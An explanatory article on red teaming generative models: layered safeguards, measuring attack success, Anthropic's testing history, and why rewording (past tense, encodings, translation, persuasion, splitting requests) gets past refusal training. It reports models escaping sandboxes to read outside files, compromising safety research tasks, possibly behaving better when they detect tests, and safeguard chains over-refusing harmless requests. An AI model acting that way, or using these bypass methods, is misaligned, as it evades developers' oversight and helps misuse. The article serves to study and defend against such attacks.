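# Red teaming generative models, and how rephrasing and fine-tuning get past their safeguards

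## Generative models, their safeguards, and what red teaming tests

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. It learns from enormous collections of existing material, and some of what it learns could help people do harm, such as how to write malicious software or fake a sexual image of a real person. Developers respond with layered safeguards, so that each can catch what the others miss. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards, often by rephrasing a refused request, which means changing its wording, form or framing while still asking for the same thing.

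Jailbreaks have become harder to find, but they still work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that their success rate is falling but still relatively high. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from American war games of the 1960s, in which a "red" side played the Soviet bloc, and computer security later borrowed it. Red teams change their approach according to what they see, whereas a benchmark has fixed tasks and scoring so that anyone can give two models the same test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming typically produces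 an existence proof, which shows that a weakness exists but not how many there are.

If the red team finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how hard it searched. Real attackers may try much harder, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser blocking thresholds. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, since they might otherwise share blind spots.

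### One request, start to finish

People mostly use the strongest models as a hosted service. The weights, the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned, stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests to them. Suppose someone asks such a service for help breaking into a company's network. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the series of safeguards that an imaginary but realistic developer would use against such a request.

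The first layer is an identity check, done before the user types anything. It ties the account to a person, so that someone who loses an account has trouble opening another. Next, the request goes through a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks what it scores as harmful. If this input classifier blocks the request, it also logs the incident. Otherwise the request reaches the model, which has had refusal training to teach it to decline harmful requests. If the model answers a harmful request anyway, an output classifier checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer before it reaches the user.

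The imaginary developer's last layer of safeguards acts after the fact. The developer temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them. In egregious cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also adds any jailbreak discovered to the training data for the model and its classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours.

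Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, combines refusal training, classifiers on both requests and answers, and retrospective analysis of misuse patterns. When a classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A companion post from Anthropic also lists access controls. For some earlier models, Anthropic described more powerful classifiers that run offline after a conversation to find jailbreaks the real-time classifiers missed. It also described exemptions that let some users access a model without the output restrictions.

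OpenAI also has a layer of safeguards at the account level. Its *Cybersecurity checks* page for software developers describes automated monitoring that can temporarily limit access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. The layers can also affect each other. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

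Safeguards also block some harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, because a wider margin lets fewer harmful ones through.

### What survives a download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Most of the chain above is separate from the model, so it is missing when someone runs the downloaded weights.

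| Layer | Who runs it | Does it survive when someone downloads the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer, before training | Yes |
| Refusal training | The developer, during training | Yes, until someone trains or edits it away |
| Account check | The provider | No |
| Input classifier | The provider | No |
| Output classifier | The provider | No |
| Monitoring and bans | The provider | No |
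| Later patches | The provider | No, existing copies stay as they were |

The provider's rows list deployment-side controls, which run on the provider's servers and are not in the weights. Whoever hosts a downloaded model can build new controls, though someone who wants harmful answers won't. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, tells businesses that they may need to build their own. It also states that OpenAI can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release. A developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot make people adopt it.

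The two safeguards that do survive, filtering and refusal training, work differently. Filtering keeps material out of the training data, so the model never learns some of what an attacker wants. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in place. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can undo refusal training.

### How much protection several layers give

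The case for stacking safeguards is a multiplication. Take three layers that each miss 10% of attacks, and write M1, M2 and M3 for the event that each one misses. The chance that an attack gets past all three is

P(M1 and M2 and M3) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × P(M3 | M1 and M2),

where the bar means "given that". If the errors are independent, a miss by the first layer says nothing about the second, each factor is 0.1, and the product is 0.001, or 0.1%. But suppose that every rewording which gets past the first layer also gets past the other two. Both conditional probabilities are then 1, and the product is 10%. The developer has paid for three layers and has the protection of one.

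The outcome therefore depends on the conditional terms, which testing each layer alone does not reveal. For a long time hardly anyone measured them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the line "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

Two studies from 2026 measured this. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, looked at checks that decide whether to stop actions proposed by AI agents, which are models that carry out actions such as running commands. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that should have been stopped. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When the first judge missed an action, the second also missed it about half the time.

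Pairing an AI judge with a list of 174 text patterns worked far better. The list alone missed 13.4% of harmful actions, more than either judge, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their errors were independent. Yang also added rules to the list. These cut its miss rate by a fifth, but any panel of three judges already stopped every additional harmful action the rules caught, so a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds.

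The 1.3% figure is not reliable against a determined attacker, because none of Yang's test actions came from someone adapting to the checks, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write actions that don't match them. Even without an attacker, the list missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a domain its rules did not target.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did bring in an adaptive attacker. For two layers with miss rates p1 and p2 facing the same input, they give the exact joint miss rate as

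p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. With ρ at zero this is the plain product. For Yang's two judges ρ works out at about 0.43. A positive ρ shrinks the benefit of a second layer without wiping it out: the second layer still helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through.

They then put seven safeguards around two older open models and attacked each safeguard with prompts optimised against it. On the main target, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. A guard model, which is a safety classifier for prompts and answers, cut that to 3%. One other safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. But a second attacker, a model that rewrote its own prompts, got 19% of its attacks past the guard model with a thirtieth of the search budget.

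Much of the shared failure occurred because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place. Accounting for that difference removed 71% of the correlation among the safeguards other than the guard model. This affects how to interpret the formula, because a correlation between two layers need not mean that they have the same flaw.

Predictions made by combining separate measurements of each layer were also too optimistic. Wherever there was a detectable difference, more attacks got through the assembled chain than the separate measurements implied. The chain also refused 83% of harmless requests, against a predicted 60%. Red teams therefore have good reason to attack the whole system as users encounter it.

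### Trying again

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a safeguard has a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who uses a script to make 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, and the departures push in both directions. Requests differ in difficulty. Imagine that the 0.1% is an average over a hundred requests, one of which works 10% of the time while the other ninety-nine never work. A thousand tries at each will then crack one request in a hundred, nowhere near 63%. On the other side, attackers learn. Each refusal tells them something about where the line is, so p can climb as they go. Once they hold a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a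 domain, the search is over and the next request may go through first time. (Studies set that threshold differently. Clymer and colleagues require answers as good as unrestricted access would give.)

The provider can also learn from the attempts, and it can limit n, the number of attempts, by banning accounts. If a provider closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker in the example about a 2% chance of success. Making 1,000 attempts then takes 50 accounts, each of which has to pass the identity check. Bans don't limit attempts on a downloaded copy, because nobody is counting them.

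Bans are hard to test, though, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results get noisy. Clymer and colleagues suggest splitting the test in two. In the main trial, nobody loses an account. Instead, the organisers tell testers when they would have been banned and add a time penalty to their score. A second team works out how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and that sets the size of the penalty.

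### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report red teaming results as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, within a stated number of attempts and as judged by a stated grader. The name is slightly misleading because the rate counts requests, not attempts. A request that gets a harmful answer on the fiftieth attempt counts the same as one that gets it on the first.

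This makes it easy to get the number of attempts wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a 2023 comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31% on the same model. The new method drew 392 answers per request and used the most promising, while the old one drew only one. They also sent the requests from another study to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and reached 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different grader.

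The requests were part of the problem. The supposedly harmful set included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, and answering it is not a safeguard failure.

The choice of grader can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a grader that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% under a stricter grader, an AI model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first grader and last under the second. When the team read the answers selected from one of the models, 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English.

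A formula from Chouldechova and colleagues shows how this happens. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate from single attempts is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Take two systems that are equally unsafe, with α at 50%. If the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system's answers, it reports 60%. If it has 76% and 16% on the second's, it reports 46%. It is right 80% of the time on both, and the second system looks safer for no reason at all.

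A grader's errors matter more when each request is tried many times. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks. Over 100 answers to the same request, assuming independent errors, it will report at least one false success about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times in its original wording. The refusal-phrase grader reported success on every request. Even the stricter grader reported success on half, though the model had refused all 50 when asked once.

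## Anthropic's published red-teaming methods

Anthropic has published accounts of its own red teaming since 2022. Because the company sells the models it tests and chooses what to publish, the credibility of these accounts depends largely on how much outsiders can check. The earliest study is the easiest to check because Anthropic released the attacks themselves.

### Crowdworkers in 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and make it produce offensive or harmful answers. The workers chose their own topics. At each turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people.

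The assistant ran on one of four kinds of model, and the workers didn't know which:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it how to chat
- a prompted model, which saw 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a rejection sampling model, which wrote 16 answers and showed the worker the two that a second model, the preference model, scored as least harmful
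- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write answers that the preference model scores well

Each kind came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained the preference model on the workers' choices between pairs of answers. The model also provided a second measure of success by scoring every answer, with the lowest score used for the whole conversation.

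On that second measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds stayed about the same. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack, though they tended to avoid harm by being evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the team, because earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that the sample conversations worked well.

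The result about size is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score well on the same preference model that it used to grade them. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Larger models may have become safer or better at getting high scores from the preference model.

Human graders also had trouble rating attacks consistently. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks that the attackers had already rated. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the attackers and reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure.

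The workers also missed some kinds of attack. None asked for malicious code, although the models had learned from Python code. The data contains no requests for the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, an attack that Anthropic's own staff had found to work. Some workers, who were paid by the task, reused one fill-in-the-blank request for insults. The team also doubted that workers could judge whether an answer about weapons or drugs was accurate enough to be dangerous.

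### Biosecurity experts in 2023

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts and staff first defined the threat by specifying what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers must be to matter. Causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming answer proves little. The experts then learned to jailbreak the model through a secure interface that lacked the public service's monitoring.

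The red teamers found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but frequent in some. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become a real risk within two to three years. It reported that changes to training, and classifiers that filter answers, made harmful information harder to get.

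Outsiders can't check any of this, because the post doesn't give the number of experts, the areas they studied or how often the model answered dangerously. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold these details, since they could help an attacker, but publishing a measured speed-up over internet access wouldn't reveal dangerous information. Anthropic listed that measurement among the experiments it still wanted to run, so the central claim rested on expert judgment.

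### Seven methods

A year later, Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) described seven methods the company had tried.

| Method | Who attacks | What they work with | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy vulnerability testing | Outside experts on subjects such as child safety, elections and radicalisation | Claude and Anthropic's rules for users | Detailed findings on where answers break the rules |
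| Frontier threats | Specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous AI | The public Claude, or a version with different safeguards | Threat descriptions and new tests |
| Multilingual and multicultural | People who know the language and culture | Local topics; a Singapore project used English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay | Failures in other languages and settings |
| Automated | A language model | A behaviour to bring out | Attacks that double as training data |
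| Multimodal | Anthropic staff and outside testers | Images combined with text, before release | A check on how well the model refuses harmful combinations |
| Crowdsourced | Paid crowdworkers | Open-ended instructions in a controlled setting | A large, varied set of attacks |
| Community | Members of the public | Models from several companies | A broad range of failures |

*Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) summarises the company's view that the expert methods examine problems in depth and find subtle ones that others would miss, but are hard to scale and narrow in coverage. They often find isolated failures that are difficult to fix and reveal little about how safe the model is in ordinary use. Frontier threats work adds a security problem, because the testers end up holding dangerous information. Anthropic admits that most of its red teaming was in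 English and from an American perspective, a gap that multilingual testing fills.

Automated testing is quick and makes it easier to cover many risks. Multimodal testing matters because each new kind of input brings new ways to misuse a model. Claude 3, the model family Anthropic was releasing at the time, could read images but not generate them, so the concern was how it might respond to a harmful image paired with a question.

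Crowdsourced and community testing give breadth but less depth. They can also teach participants about AI and involve the public in testing it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's AI red team methods a needed first step* reports that thousands of people attacked models from eight companies in the main community example, a 2023 challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. But short sessions steer people towards easy targets, so harder kinds of attack may go untested. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that crowd testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on risks where attacks succeeded quickly.

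### From an expert's question to an automated test

Anthropic wants the slow, deep methods to feed the fast, broad ones. An expert's afternoon of probing produces a handful of transcripts, and a company can't repeat that for every new model. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) shows how it turns such probing into a test that runs by itself, using questions about how to vote:

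1. Staff and outside experts describe the threat. Voters might get wrong or outdated answers to sincere questions, or someone might use Claude to mislead voters.
2. The experts probe by hand. They begin with questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of ID Ohio accepts, and move on to hostile ones. They try each question several times and record the correct answer alongside Claude's.
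3. Together they look for patterns. An earlier Claude sometimes gave outdated information about registering to vote, since it had no internet access. The team settled on about ten fixes.
4. A language model reads a few of the experts' questions and writes hundreds more in the same format. One set about elections in the European Union had over 700.
5. People check a sample. Of 64 questions drawn at random from that set, they judged 89% to be relevant.
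6. Anthropic runs the whole set on several versions of the model, makes its fixes and runs the set again.

For other threats, there can be thousands of machine-written variants. The sequence is the same, and the expert mainly contributes the first three steps.

As one fix, Anthropic stated in the standing instructions Claude receives before every conversation that Claude's knowledge ended in August 2023. As another, it rewarded the model during training for sending people to authoritative sources. After the fixes, Anthropic reported a 47.2% improvement in how often Claude mentioned the date and a 10.4% improvement in how often it referred people elsewhere. The evidence for the first fix is better because the test included Claude 3 Opus both with and without its standing instructions. For the second, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the older Claude 2. Those models differ in far more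 than one training reward, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

The machine-written questions also introduce errors. Anthropic argues that a set of over 700 is large enough to compensate for the irrelevant ones. A larger set reduces random error, but if one question in nine is irrelevant, a set ten times the size will have the same proportion. With only 64 questions checked, the true share of relevant ones could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 95%.

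Anthropic kept using this process, and its *Societal Impacts* page reports over a dozen rounds of expert election testing in 2024, covering countries such as India, Mexico and South Africa. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a newer test set that pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 99.8% of them.

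Scores that high can't show whether the next model is better. Longer simulated conversations, in which the attacker works step by step towards a fake influence campaign, were harder. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run such a campaign on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but Opus 4.7 and a model called Mythos Preview completed more than half with safeguards off.

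### Attacking and retraining

Developers can also use machine-written attacks to make a model more resistant. In a loop that Anthropic described in 2024, a red-team model writes attacks likely to bring out an unwanted behaviour. A "blue team" of defenders then fine-tunes a model on the results so that it resists similar attacks. The red-team model attacks the retrained version, and the cycle repeats.

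The 2022 study used a slower version of this loop, with people as attackers. Anthropic trained the preference model on the crowdworkers' choices, then used that model to train the assistant. Anthropic (2022) wrote in a policy memo that models trained on red-team data were generally less susceptible to attack.

Retraining only helps against attacks similar to those the red model came up with, and the red model may keep returning to the same few ideas. The grader can narrow the search further. Feffer and colleagues point out that the classifiers used in automated red teaming were trained on existing collections of offensive text, which cover only some kinds of harm. The grader counts an attack that brings out any other kind as a failure, so the attack drops out of the loop. The developer also has to keep some attacks out of training, because otherwise a better score may only mean that the model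 has learned to resist the attacks used to test it.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Anthropic had a dedicated Frontier Red Team, though much of its work doesn't involve attacking safeguards. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, describes a group inside both the policy and the research organisations that studies what models can do, including whether they could design biological weapons, improve themselves or run a business. In one 2025 project that Anthropic lists on the team's blog, Claude managed a small automated shop in the office for about a month.

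In late November 2026, the featured posts on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page covered cryptography, software verification and a service that finds vulnerabilities in open-source code. The methods testers use to attack Claude's safeguards appear instead in the system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) and in accounts of outside testing.

Outside testers now get far more help than the 2022 crowdworkers did. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic's work with two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave their testers versions of the model that don't refuse, documents on how the safeguards work, a list of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. With the scores, a tester can see whether a change in wording brought a blocked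 request closer to getting through. A real attacker sees only the block, so it is more reassuring when these testers find no way through.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported internal and external red teaming of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It also judged that Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards at all. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

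In its system cards, Anthropic increasingly treats the model itself as a possible attacker. In September 2026 it disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

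That is a large improvement, but both 5.2 models also flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model did. Some of the better behaviour may therefore come from the models detecting the test. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Biology testing has also changed since 2023. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card on an exercise in which participants wrote research reports using Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

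These figures are more informative than anything in the 2023 post, but they are still people's estimates of how they would have done without the model, which a comparison group would measure. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the next biology threshold, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it.

### The dispute over standards

In 2023 a US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying who should do it, how, or what they should report. Feffer and colleagues examined six published cases of red teaming by companies, two of them Anthropic's. All six exercises found problematic or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the published accounts included examples of the harmful behaviour. Developers usually disclosed their spending on crowdworkers but not on experts.

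They also describe a conflict of interest. A company's own red team may never recommend holding a model back, while an outside team might recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it. They argue that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

Feffer and colleagues object that outsiders can't tell good red teaming from bad. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and in every case they studied, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They ask for reports that give, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests it ran.

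Anthropic's accounts cover that list unevenly. The 2022 study reports pay, instructions, scoring and data, and puts the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more. The election post gives the measures and the retest but not the cost. The biosecurity post gives the hours and general descriptions of the fixes, but no target or measured result. Anthropic has published least where the possible harm is greatest, which is defensible on security grounds but means the public has to take the most important results on trust.

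The finding that nobody held back a model is out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic cited the large increase in the model's capabilities, so the decision did not come from a red team breaking the safeguards. Still, the company withheld its strongest model from general release because of its own assessment, which suggests that testing is more than a formality.

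Anthropic agrees with its critics that red teaming lacks standards. In a 2022 memo, it complained that the field had no shared norms or technical standards. In 2024 it asked governments to fund both independent testers and standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also proposed certifying professional red teams, giving vetted outsiders access to models, and tying red teaming to conditions for developing or releasing new models. The executive order had told NIST to write standards, but Lazzaro noted in June 2024 that they had not arrived. In 2026 Logan Graham, the head of the Frontier Red Team, was still calling for industry-wide standards in an interview covered by Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*.

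A standard procedure would not by itself make results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately. They draw a parallel with medicine, where researchers would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Comparing attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts is the same kind of mistake.

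Another gap is the lack of a baseline, without which a red team can show that a safeguard failed but not how much the failure helped an attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises that stop as soon as harmful text appears, without testing whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a web search. This criticism applies directly to the 2023 biosecurity work.

Other critics think red teaming is too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that it concentrates on technical flaws in models and neglects decades of experience in computer security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own red teaming, answers some of the scepticism by describing attacks on complete products. Anthropic's recent work also covers the classifiers around the model, so this criticism applies less to Anthropic now than it did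 in 2022.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) examines who decides what counts as harm, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes large public exercises. In the 2022 study, crowdworkers decided for themselves what was harmful, and they and the reviewers often disagreed. A company can get more consistent ratings by writing the definition itself, but it is then judging its own models by its own rules.

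### How much a clean result is worth

A company's admissions of failure are the easiest part of a self-report to believe, since it has little reason to invent them, but they can be hard to find. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this finding, but under a reassuring headline. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce several of the system card's strongest benchmark results. Simula found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either on some points.

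Reports of finding nothing need more care. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a result should change our minds. Suppose that a risky model gives a harmful answer to a share p1 of test prompts and an acceptable one to a smaller share p0. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the risky one are multiplied by

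((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))^n.

A model with a 50% prior probability of being risky might give no harmful responses to 520 test prompts. If risky models respond harmfully to 1% of prompts and safer models to 0.5%, this result cuts the probability that the model is risky to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to about 44%. Test sets of ordinary size can therefore provide strong evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones, which include the catastrophes that worry people most.

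A skilled red team can do much better than a fixed set of prompts because it doesn't have to wait for a rare failure to turn up by chance. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would break a risky model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails to break the model, the probability that the model is risky falls from 50% to 10%. A fixed set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that at the lower harm rates. But if the campaign would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure lowers the probability only to 40%.

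Likewise, the 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 don't show how likely the testers were to find a universal jailbreak if one was within reach. Anthropic could estimate this by measuring how often comparable testers break a system with known weaknesses, and publish the results.

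## Experiments on rewording refused requests

In refusal training, a developer shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. The examples can't cover every way of asking, so the model has to generalise from them and may refuse a request in one wording but answer it in another. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for this that researchers still use.

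### Competing goals and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues call one cause "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually fit together, but a user can add an innocent-looking instruction, such as a rule about style, that is hard to follow while refusing. Because training has rewarded the model for following such instructions, it may follow this one and start to answer. Its training on ordinary text then favours continuing, because few texts begin helpfully and then break off into a refusal.

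The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Models learn to predict text from a far larger and more varied collection than developers use for safety training, so they can process languages, codes and formats that the safety examples never covered. A model may be able to follow a request in one of these forms but fail to refuse it.

Researchers tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red teaming, and labelled the answers by hand. With no rewording, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none. An attacker who could choose from 28 methods for each request could get both models to answer all 32.

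Some of the tests examined why the attacks worked. Two attacks relied on instructions about how to phrase the answer. When the team replaced these with similar instructions that didn't conflict with refusing, success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other. To test mismatched generalisation, the team used a standard encoding that makes text look like random characters. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, compared with only 3% for the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to decode them.

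Wei and colleagues therefore argue that making models larger won't solve the problem. A larger model can process more forms of language, which safety training then also has to cover. The conflict between goals comes from what developers reward, which doesn't change with size. They call for "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a classifier can't flag a message it can't decode.

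Training a model against one known attack also did little to protect it from others. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful role-play request in the test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless one. But it was still fully vulnerable to an attacker who could switch methods.

The two causes are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect because the team couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. The causes can also act together. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining methods, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that attacks a model resists individually may work when combined.

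### Kinds of rephrasing

| Kind of rephrasing | Layer it tends to defeat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and register | Refusal training, sometimes the input classifier | Most safety examples are direct requests in everyday prose |
| Language and script | Refusal training, and input classifiers trained mainly on English | The model knows many languages that its safety examples barely cover |
| Encoding | Input classifier, and sometimes refusal training | A small classifier may not be able to decode what the main model can read |
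| Fictional or professional framing | Refusal training | The framing presents a legitimate task, so helpfulness pulls against refusal |
| Persuasion | Refusal training | It adds reasons to comply while the request stays the same |
| Splitting a request over several questions | Classifiers that read one message at a time | Each question looks harmless by itself |

The entries on refusal training are better supported than those on classifiers, since most experiments attack a model with no separate classifier. The classifier entries are mostly inferences from what each classifier can read. Unless the attacker can also get the answer disguised, rewording is less useful against an output classifier, because a harmful answer contains harmful material however the user asked for it.

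Some kinds of rewording work much better than others. The translation attack tested by Nguyen and colleagues showed that an unfamiliar language may get past a refusal without producing anything useful. Persuasion has a moderate effect. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites a study of 126,000 conversations in which seven persuasion principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35% to 51% on average. In other work that Jordan cites, conversations that start innocently and escalate, which is close to splitting a request, succeeded much more often, at average rates of 84% to 94%.

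### A change of tense

One of the simplest rewordings changes only the grammar. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. With 20 attempts at each request, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%. A single attempt reached 57%, so repetition explains only part of the increase.

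The 88% comes from a GPT-4 grader. A Llama 3 grader gave 65%, and a rule-based grader gave 73%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the GPT-4 grader gave 53% and the Llama 3 grader gave 25%. The effect was large with all three graders, but its size is uncertain.

The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as graded by GPT-4. So the past tense had an effect beyond rewording in general. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety examples may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat history as less harmful. They didn't test either explanation.

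For most models, the attack nearly always worked on requests about hacking and fraud, but it worked less often on requests about harassment and sexual content. Those requests tend to contain telltale words that remain when the tense changes, which suggests that refusals depend partly on vocabulary.

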